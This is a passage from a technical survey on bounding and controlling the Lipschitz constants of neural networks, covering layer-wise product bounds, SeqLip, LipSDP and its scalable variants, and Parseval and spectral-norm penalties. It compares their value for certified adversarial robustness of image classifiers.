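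Their evidence concerns which features a network uses. On images that pair a digit with an uninformative block, their penalty did better than the input-gradient penalty at keeping the network from relying on the block. The Swin Transformer results make it easier to judge how much the remaining features matter for adversarial robustness. The penalised network came within five points of adversarial training under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes attacks on individual wrong classes.

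All of these penalties act only on training images, and their effect may not carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, input gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey discusses gradient penalties, along with penalties on weights, activations and class margins, as ways to encourage a small Lipschitz constant during training. A gradient penalty gives no certificate, because the slope at a finite set of images does not bound the slope anywhere else.

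## Why layer-wise bounds grow loose with depth

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, and so the simplest route to a certificate, uses the weights alone. A plain feedforward network alternates linear maps with an activation $\rho$ that acts on each unit separately:

$$f(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K .$$

Suppose that two functions $g$ and $h$ have Lipschitz constants $L_g$ and $L_h$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves $h(x)$ by at most $L_h d$, which in turn moves $g(h(x))$ by at most $L_g L_h d$. Constants therefore multiply when functions are chained. The biases $b_k$ drop out of any difference between two outputs, the constant of a linear map is its spectral norm (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector), and the constant of ReLU is 1. The result is the layer-wise product bound,

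$$L\;\le\;\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2 .$$

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first applying this bound to a neural network. The bound takes little computation. The power method finds the direction that $W$ stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $W$ and then by its transpose. For a convolution, whose full matrix would be enormous, Scaman and Virmaux compute the same product by automatic differentiation, because $W^\top Wx$ is the gradient of $\frac12\|Wx\|_2^2$.

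Where a network adds two branches, their constants add. A residual block, which computes $x+g(x)$, therefore has a bound of $1+L_g$. The 50-layer image network ResNet50 has 16 such blocks in a row, and even if every $L_g$ were 1, their combined bound would be $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

### Where the slack comes from

Let $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$. $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and $W_2$ reverses both changes. The pair therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. Ten such pairs in a row still leave the input unchanged, but the bound grows to $4^{10}$, about a million. The certified radius shrinks by the same factor, although the predictions and margins stay the same.

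The bound is loose here because the two layers stretch different directions. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that if the product of several square matrices is the identity, the product bound $B$ equals 1 exactly when each matrix $W_k$ stretches all directions equally. The inverse of $W_k$ is the product of the other matrices, so its norm is at most $B/\|W_k\|_2$. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $W_k$, which equals $\|W_k\|_2\|W_k^{-1}\|_2$, is therefore at most $B$. A single matrix with a ratio of 4 thus makes the bound at least 4.

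Putting a ReLU between the two matrices doesn't prevent the cancellation, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. Kuang and colleagues point out that this rescaling can make the product bound arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also lower the bound. They searched for the scaling factors that minimise it on a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, and in 31 seconds the search reduced the bound from 26.8 to 21.9.

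Activations add slack of their own. At an input $x$, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is

$$J(x)=W_K\,D_{K-1}(x)\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 ,$$

where $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The product bound replaces each $D_k$ with its largest possible norm, 1, as though the strongest part of the signal always passed through. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme case. If $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$, the bound from $x$ to $z$ is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

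Biases determine which units are active together, but the product bound does not depend on them. For example, suppose 2,000 ReLU units all receive the same scalar input with weight 1, and the network's output is the sum of half of them minus the sum of the other half. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt{2000}$, so the bound is 2,000. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If each added unit is instead paired with a subtracted one that switches on at a slightly larger input, each pair forms a ramp of slope 1. The constant is then 1 if the 1,000 ramps do not overlap and 1,000 if they coincide. Kuang and colleagues proved that such examples exist at any width for both ReLU and tanh.

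Finally, a network may be steepest far from any real input. The function $t+1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-5)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1,001, but its slope is 1 for every valid pixel value between 0 and 1.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux measured how much of the slack comes from misaligned layers. Each weight matrix stretches one input direction, $v_k$, the most and maps it to an output direction, $u_k$. The product bound is exact only if the activation between each pair of adjacent layers turns $u_k$ into $v_{k+1}$. An activation can't do this in general, because it can only shrink or remove individual coordinates.

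Their refinement, SeqLip, keeps the activation in the calculation but lets each unit's slope take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input. It splits every matrix into its singular value decomposition, $W_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$, and bounds one junction at a time:

$$L\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\;\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^{n_i}}\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1}V_{i+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,U_i\tilde\Sigma_i\big\|_2 .$$

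Here $n_i$ is the width of layer $i$. The first and last matrices enter with their full singular values ($\tilde\Sigma=\Sigma$). Each matrix in between belongs to two junctions and enters each with the square roots of its singular values. For the ten cancelling pairs, with ReLUs between the layers, the first and last junctions each contribute a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the others a factor of 1, so the SeqLip bound is 2, compared with a million for the product.

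Finding the maximum over $\sigma$ is hard. A computer can try every on/off pattern in a layer of up to 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which came within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check it. But a greedy search can miss the maximum and return too small a number, so greedy SeqLip only estimates an upper bound and can't support a certificate.

They also worked out the most that the refinement can gain. Suppose that each matrix has one dominant singular value, that the layers are very wide, and that $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ are independent random directions. Then the factor at each junction is the largest value of $|\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i|$. The best $\sigma$ keeps the terms of one sign and drops the rest. For independent standard normal numbers $U$ and $V$, the average of the positive part of $UV$ is

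$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|U|\;\mathbb E|V|=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}=\tfrac1\pi ,$$

so each junction lowers the bound by a factor of $\pi$. A network with five linear layers has four junctions, and the bound falls by $\pi^4$, or about 97.

Trained networks don't meet these assumptions, because training couples neighbouring layers and the other singular values are rarely negligible. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first in every layer, the theorem guarantees a factor of 0.54 per junction instead of 0.32. If it is half the first, the theorem guarantees no improvement.

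### The gap in trained networks

To measure the gap, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a grid search approximates the true Lipschitz constant very well.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

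The true constant stayed around 7 up to seven layers and reached 17 at ten. Over the same range, the product bound grew from 5 times the true constant to more than 1,100 times. SeqLip was still 144 times the true constant at ten layers, so misalignment between neighbouring layers accounts for only part of the gap. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the product bound was 36 million and greedy SeqLip gave about 5.5 million.

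Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to a large modern network, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training image. When they measured it on 200,000 images, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. The product was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A certified radius calculated from such a bound is far smaller than any change an image file can store.

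They trust the lower bound more, and they illustrate why with a problem that has two inputs and three classes. They trained a ReLU network to 100% accuracy on points from three overlapping clusters. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 136. A search over a million points across the whole input square found 144, and the product bound was 389. The network was steepest near its decision boundaries, which pass close to the training points, so the slope at some training points was nearly the maximum.

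A million points can't cover the space of photographs, so Khromov and Singh tried harder inputs for larger networks. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms for an 18-layer network and blended them into a million new images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about the steepness near the data, which they call the effective Lipschitz constant. It is little evidence about the global constant, because blends of images occupy a tiny part of the input space. Sampling can also miss narrow steep regions such as those in Goodfellow's staircase.

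### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so an algorithm that is fast on every such network almost certainly doesn't exist. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study a simpler network in which the difficulty is easy to see:

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^n \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x).$$

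At any input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors $a_r$ of the units that are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors $a_r$ can produce. The maximum can run over all subsets because the subset with the longest sum is always the set of units that are on at some input. If $z$ is that sum, then $z$ itself is such an input. Removing a chosen vector that points away from $z$ would make the sum longer, and so would adding an omitted vector that points towards $z$. Since $z$ is already the longest sum, the units that are on at $z$ are the chosen ones.

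For the vectors $(3,0)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, the longest subset sum is the first vector alone, with length 3, while the product bound is 5.7. The number of subsets grows from eight for three vectors to about $10^{30}$ for 100. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for these networks, which have no biases or negative output weights.

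The problem is easier when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, 100 units can produce at most 200 on/off patterns, and a computer can check them all. The number of patterns grows roughly like $n^{d-1}$ for $n$ units and $d$ inputs, so checking them all is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, where $d$ is 3,072. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact algorithm can have a running time in which the power of $n$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier.

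### Semidefinite bounds

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation never increases a change. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never reverse one. If a unit's input changes by $\Delta a$, its output changes by some $\Delta z$ between 0 and $\Delta a$, and so

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta a-\Delta z)\ge 0 .$$

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method called LipSDP on this inequality. For one hidden layer, $\Delta a = W_1\Delta x$, and the method looks for non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$, one for each unit, and the smallest $L$ such that

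$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta a_i-\Delta z_i)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. For changes that the network can really produce, the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side can't be negative either, which makes $L$ a valid bound. The condition requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, and minimising $L^2$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can take to its global optimum.

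The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt2$, or about 5.1, and LipSDP gives 3. LipSDP's bound is loose because its condition allows one unit to be on while the other is off, although both units here switch at zero. For the cancelling pair of diagonal matrices with a ReLU between them, LipSDP gives exactly 1.

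Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the product bound corresponds to one choice of multipliers, so the optimum is never looser than the product. But LipSDP, like the product, ignores the biases. In the example with 2,000 units, its bound is at least 1,000 wherever the ramps lie, because the bound must also hold for biases that make the ramps coincide.

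Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of their method. One uses a single multiplier per layer, one uses a multiplier per unit, and the third, meant to be the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of units. The first two are sound, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that the third is wrong. It assumes that if one unit's input rises by more than another's, its output also rises by more. But if one ReLU's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input rises more and only the second output changes. Pauli and colleagues also built a two-unit tanh network that closely follows a cosine, with a steepest slope near 1. For this network, the third version accepts any positive number as a bound.

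A bound's tightness is hard to judge when the true constant is unknown. Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the constant. For a ReLU network, the norm is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input activates every unit. Otherwise it can exceed the true constant, as in the network where the norm is a million and the true constant is 0.

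*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) gives a rough idea of the remaining gap from a small study of one MNIST network. The product bound was 2,042 and a tighter bound was 801, while the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two test images was 18.9. The true constant may be well above 18.9, because each ratio averages the slope along the line between two images.

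### What the scalable versions can reach

The solver's matrix has a row for every unit in the network, and solving time rises steeply with the matrix's size. With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. They bounded a network of 50,000 units in 12 minutes, but only by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds, which reintroduces the product bound's slack at every split. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels on a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 units, more than that entire network.

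Later work uses the fact that each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. ECLipsE (2024) goes through the network one layer at a time and solves a small semidefinite program for each. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with depth. The same paper reports that another method, EP-LipSDP, turns the whole semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound.

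The fastest variant, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. For a network with $l$ hidden layers it starts from $M_1=I$ and repeats

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2},\qquad M_{k+1}=2\lambda_kI-\lambda_k^2\,W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top ,$$

and the bound is the square root of $\|W_{l+1}M_{l+1}^{-1}W_{l+1}^\top\|_2$. On the cancelling pair it gives 2.87, between the product's 4 and the true 1, because one multiplier per layer can't treat the two coordinates differently. Syed and Hu noticed that each $\lambda_k$ also ignores the layers that follow. They derived several other formulas of this kind, some of which replace the spectral norm with sums of absolute values, and combined them into bounds that were consistently tighter than those of ECLipsE-Fast.

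*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reduces the slack from regions far from the data by restricting the inputs to a ball around one image. It then computes, layer by layer, the range of each unit's input. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0, so the semidefinite condition has to cover fewer possible slopes. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre. The computation grows linearly with depth, but the method covers only feedforward networks.

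These methods scale much better with depth than with width. Even on the three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, ECLipsE took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to reach a bound of 17.9. Kuang and colleagues' search over scaling factors had achieved more than half of that improvement in about a ninth of the time. Syed and Hu wrote in 2025 that scaling LipSDP to very large networks was still an open question, and for those networks the product remains the most popular bound.

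### Attention has no global constant

Transformers pose a more basic problem. Their attention layers replace each token, a vector that represents one patch of an image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between tokens. In the simplest case there are two tokens, each a single number, $s$ and $t$. The new value of the first is

$$y=p\,s+(1-p)\,t,\qquad p=\frac{e^{s^2}}{e^{s^2}+e^{st}} .$$

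At $s=0$, the two weights are equal and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $s$ is $\frac12+\frac{t^2}{4}$. This is 25.5 for $t=10$ and about 2,500 for $t=100$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no finite upper bound. It grows with the size of the tokens because the input affects both the weights and the values they multiply.

Because of a 2020 proof by Kim and co-workers, Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of vision transformers. A transformer can still have a finite constant over the limited range of valid images, but a product of layer constants taken over all possible inputs can't show this. Such a product also can't certify the Swin Transformers that were trained with a gradient penalty and came close to matching adversarial training.

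### When the product bound is exact

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does a chain of square orthogonal layers without activations. The chain's true Lipschitz constant and its product bound are therefore both 1. Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rectangular matrix with a spectral norm of 1. A matrix with orthonormal columns, which can widen the signal, preserves every length. A matrix with orthonormal rows, which can narrow it, preserves the length of vectors in its row space and maps vectors orthogonal to that space to zero.

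If a layer maps a single number $x$ to $(x,0)$ and the next layer keeps only the second coordinate, each has a constant of 1 but the output is always 0. This can happen only when a narrowing layer follows a widening one. If the widths never increase, each product of matrices still has orthonormal rows and the bound stays exact. The bound is also exact if the widths never decrease, or if they shrink first and grow later. In any other network, it is exact only if each narrowing layer preserves at least one direction that the earlier layers pass on without shrinking.

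Activations can make the bound loose even when the weight matrices are orthogonal. If a ReLU is followed by the orthogonal matrix $-I$ and a second ReLU, the output is zero for every input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, while the bound is 1. Kuang and colleagues avoid this by replacing each unit's output with the pair $\cos z$ and $\sin z$. The derivatives of the pair are $-\sin z$ and $\cos z$, whose squares sum to 1, so a small change in $z$ produces a change of the same size in the pair.

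They trained such networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product bound, and compared them with four designs whose guarantees are based on the same kind of matrix inequality as LipSDP. Across ten limits on the Lipschitz constant between 10 and 100, their networks had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits. With ReLU and the same penalty, the loss at the tightest limit was six times higher. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, so MNIST is too easy to show whether the lower training loss helps on new images.

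## Parseval and spectral-norm penalties on the weights

A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, but a network applies the same weights to every input. A penalty that shrinks the spectral norms of the weight matrices therefore lowers the layer-wise product bound over the whole input space. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, wanted networks that are insensitive to perturbations of test images, and adversarial training smooths a network only around training images. They added the squared spectral norm of each matrix to the loss:

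$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\|W_k\|_2^2 .$$

If $v$ is the input direction that $W$ stretches most, $u$ the direction of $Wv$ and $\sigma$ the stretch factor, the gradient of $\frac12\|W\|_2^2$ is $\sigma uv^\top$. A gradient descent step on this penalty reduces the stretch of $v$ and does not change the stretch of perpendicular directions. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, reduces the stretch in every direction. For a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, a step that shrinks the largest by a tenth gives 3.6, 0.9 and 0.45 with weight decay, but 3.6, 1 and 0.5 with the spectral-norm penalty.

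Yoshida and Miyato studied generalisation and mainly compared clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, a convolutional network reached 90.4% with the spectral-norm penalty, 89.8% without it and 88.4% with single-step adversarial training.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed every singular value of a weight matrix towards 1, the small ones up as well as the large ones down. For a matrix with no more rows than columns, this makes the rows orthonormal. The penalty is

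$$R(W)=\frac{\beta}{4}\,\|WW^\top-I\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. (Cisse and colleagues write $\beta/2$ and drop a factor of 2 from the gradient.) Minimising the penalty fully after each weight update would take too long, so they take one gradient step on it:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

This step keeps the singular directions of $W$ and changes each singular value $\sigma$ by $\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$, so values between 0 and 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. With their CIFAR-10 setting of $\beta=0.0003$, a singular value of 2 falls by only 0.0018 in one step. Near 1, the distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,700 steps, or roughly four passes over the training set.

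Rows of length 1 must also be perpendicular to keep the matrix's spectral norm at 1. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1, for example, stretches their common direction by a factor of 10.

Residual blocks need separate treatment, because adding two branches adds their Lipschitz constants. Parseval networks replace the sum $x+g(x)$ with a weighted average $\alpha_1x+\alpha_2g(x)$, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If $g$ has a constant of at most 1, so does the average. Training adjusts the weights and, after each update, moves them to the nearest pair that meets these constraints. For example, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2.

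In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Parseval training left the weight matrices' singular values tightly clustered around 1. Capturing 99% of the variation in the second layer's outputs took 82.6% of their dimensions, compared with 1.5% after ordinary training with weight decay. Cisse and colleagues interpret this as better use of the network's capacity.

### What the penalties cost

The Parseval step needs two matrix products per layer and no pass through the network. For a convolution with $c$ output channels, applied at $n\times n$ positions to a batch of $B$ images, the two products take $2c/(Bn^2)$ times as many multiplications as the layer's forward pass. The widest layers of the 28-layer CIFAR-10 networks have 640 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, so with batches of 128 the ratio is 0.16. A forward and backward pass together take about as long as three forward passes, so the step adds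 roughly 5% to the training time of those layers and much less to that of earlier layers.

For a fully connected layer with 2,048 units and batches of 100, however, the same count gives 41 forward passes through the layer. Cisse and colleagues therefore updated a random 30% of the rows each time, which reduces the figure to about 4.

The spectral-norm penalty needs only the direction $v$. Weights change little between updates, so one step of power iteration per update, starting from the previous $v$, keeps the estimate current. On a real convolution, each step applies the layer and its transpose once to a single image-sized input, which adds about 0.5% to the computation at a batch size of 128 but about two-thirds at a batch size of 1. Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, point out that storing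 these directions, each as large as its layer's input, can take too much memory for three-dimensional medical scans. For convolutions that filter each channel separately, they compute the norm from the filter's Fourier transform, which adds about 2% to the time per epoch on ImageNet. By comparison, adversarial training with seven PGD steps multiplies the number of passes by eight.

### Lipschitz-margin training

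Neither penalty depends on the margins, but Lipschitz-margin training does. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class, where $c$ is the radius to be certified. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, since $L$ grows with them. If $c$ is very large, the best solution is a constant function, so $c$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. The method computes $L$ as a product over layers by power iteration, which adds about as much computation as one more image per batch.

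### The original robustness tests

Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and gave the perturbation's size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Their largest perturbation, at 33 decibels, has 1/45 of the image's Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 that is 1.4/255 per colour value if one computes the ratio after standardising the images, and 3/255 if one computes it before. The table gives the accuracy (%) of their residual networks on CIFAR-10.

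| Network | Clean | 1/316 of image length | 1/100 | 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.5 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.1 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 84.5 |

Parseval training improved accuracy on clean inputs and under the smaller perturbations. At the largest perturbation, it raised accuracy by two points, while adversarial training raised it by almost 18. Combining the two did no better than adversarial training alone, and on CIFAR-100 at that perturbation size it did worse (39.6% against 51.8%).

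FGSM was a weak attack by later standards. Experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with 67% accuracy under FGSM may have almost none under PGD. The table's results for adversarially trained networks are also suspect, because those networks were trained on single-step perturbations, and Qin and colleagues later found that such training can leave no robustness to a strong attack. The constraint and the attack also used different norms. Cisse and colleagues constrained the Euclidean length of the rows, which targets $\ell_2$ perturbations, but FGSM perturbs in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

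Tsuzuku and colleagues ran a stronger test on the SVHN digits with the same 16-layer residual architecture. They used 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the prediction. The table gives accuracy (%) by perturbation size.

| Training method | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
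| Parseval | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The Parseval and spectral-norm penalties did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their own method did better because it enlarges the margins and because its $L$ includes the batch normalisation layers, which cancel the effect of the penalty in the other networks.

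### A soft penalty is not a bound

Training with a penalty balances the penalty against the loss, so the weights can end up with larger norms than intended. If each of 28 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05 instead of 1, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 3.9, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) accordingly list Parseval networks among the methods that give no formal guarantee.

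One can still measure the spectral norms after training and certify robustness with their product, provided the measurements aren't too low. Power iteration can underestimate a norm, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction term that makes the result an upper bound with a known probability. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance that the bound fails is below $10^{-12}$.

A stricter option is to divide a matrix by its spectral norm whenever the norm exceeds a limit, which scales down every direction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, instead lower only the singular values above the limit. With a limit of 1, division turns singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 0.25 and 0.125, while clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.5. The difference matters most in networks without batch normalisation, which would otherwise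 restore the lost signal. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network without it reached 92.1% clean accuracy with clipping and 19.8% with one of the division methods.

### The norm of a convolution

Yoshida and Miyato penalised the norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel, which can be smaller than the norm of the much larger matrix for the whole convolution. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 has a reshaped norm of 1, but it triples a constant image away from the borders. Each input pixel enters up to nine outputs, so the true norm can be up to $\sqrt9=3$ times the reshaped one. Over ten layers, the product of the reshaped norms could be too small by a factor of up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

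Cisse and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the layer's output by the square root of the kernel's size. The resulting bound is valid but often loose. For example, a 3×3 kernel that copies the centre pixel has a norm of 1, and the division reduces it to 1/3.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, ran power iteration on the convolution itself, using the transposed convolution that deep learning libraries provide. Unlike reshaping, this controlled the norm properly, and it gave better generalisation. But the computation grows with the size of the image. Fourier methods are exact only when the convolution wraps around at the image edges, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that under ordinary padding the error of these methods rises sharply with the number of channels.

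Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, removed the dependence on image size. They treat the kernel $K$ as a four-dimensional array and define

$$\|K\|_\sigma=\max\Big|\sum_{a,b,c,d}K_{abcd}\,u_a\,v_b\,y_c\,z_d\Big| ,$$

where $u$, $v$, $y$ and $z$ are complex vectors of length 1, for the output channels, input channels, height and width. For a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$, the norm of the convolution $T$ satisfies

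$$\|K\|_\sigma\;\le\;\|T\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma .$$

The upper bound holds because a convolution acts on each spatial wave separately. Along the kernel's height, a wave is a vector of $h$ complex numbers with absolute value 1, so its norm is $\sqrt h$. Along the width, its norm is $\sqrt w$. Scaling both vectors to norm 1 gives the factor $\sqrt{hw}$.

This bound is never looser than the same factor times the norm of any reshaped kernel. For the kernel of thirds it gives 3, the exact value for large images. It also gives 3 for the kernel that copies one pixel, whose true norm is 1, so the worst-case error is still a factor of 3. The search for the best four vectors can give too small a value if it stops at a local maximum or uses real vectors in place of complex ones. An underestimate would invalidate a certificate, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts when no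 good starting point is available.

### Batch normalisation restores the scale

Batch normalisation standardises each channel and then applies a learned scale. After training, it multiplies channel $i$ by $\gamma_i/\sqrt{s_i^2+\epsilon}$, where $\gamma_i$ is the learned scale, $s_i^2$ the channel's average variance during training and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If a penalty makes the preceding convolution ten times smaller, $s_i$ also becomes ten times smaller and the multiplier ten times larger, so the function stays almost the same.

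Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that as they clipped the spectral norm of a convolution to smaller values in a two-layer MNIST network, the norm of the batch normalisation layer grew, and the norm of the two together fell only slightly. They also clipped the layers of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network to a spectral norm of 1 and attacked it with 50-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
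|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Clipped, with batch normalisation | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Clipped, without batch normalisation | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

The attacks were mild enough that the ordinary network kept 22% accuracy under PGD. The comparison also lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation may account for part of the gain. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) restates the result and the accompanying loss of clean accuracy. Batch normalisation can't always be removed, since a larger architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, stayed near chance without it.

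One can instead clip each convolution jointly with its batch normalisation layer. This kept clean accuracy at 94.6%, but accuracy under PGD with a radius of 0.02 was only 25.0%. Clipping the two layers separately gave 90.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% under PGD.

Transformers use layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a single input's features. Luo (2025) explains in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that the layer's slope grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. Penalties on the weights therefore can't bound this slope, and one design, LipsFormer, replaces the layer with a version that only subtracts the mean.

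### Alongside adversarial training

Weight constraints have helped most in combination with adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues divided each layer by its norm whenever the norm exceeded a limit chosen on validation images. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 against perturbations whose $\ell_2$ norm was 5% of the average image's. With single-step perturbations, the constraint lowered accuracy under attack from 98% to 93% on the training images and raised it from 54% to 63% on the test images. With 15-step perturbations, the gain on test images was 11 percentage points. The constraint alone improved robustness less than adversarial training alone.

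These gains probably come from reduced overfitting. The constrained networks were much harder to fit to random labels, and adversarial training usually leaves a wide gap between training and test robustness. But these networks were small and had no batch normalisation, weight decay or dropout. The residual networks of Cisse and colleagues already had such regularisation, and combining the constraint with adversarial training added almost nothing there under the larger perturbations.

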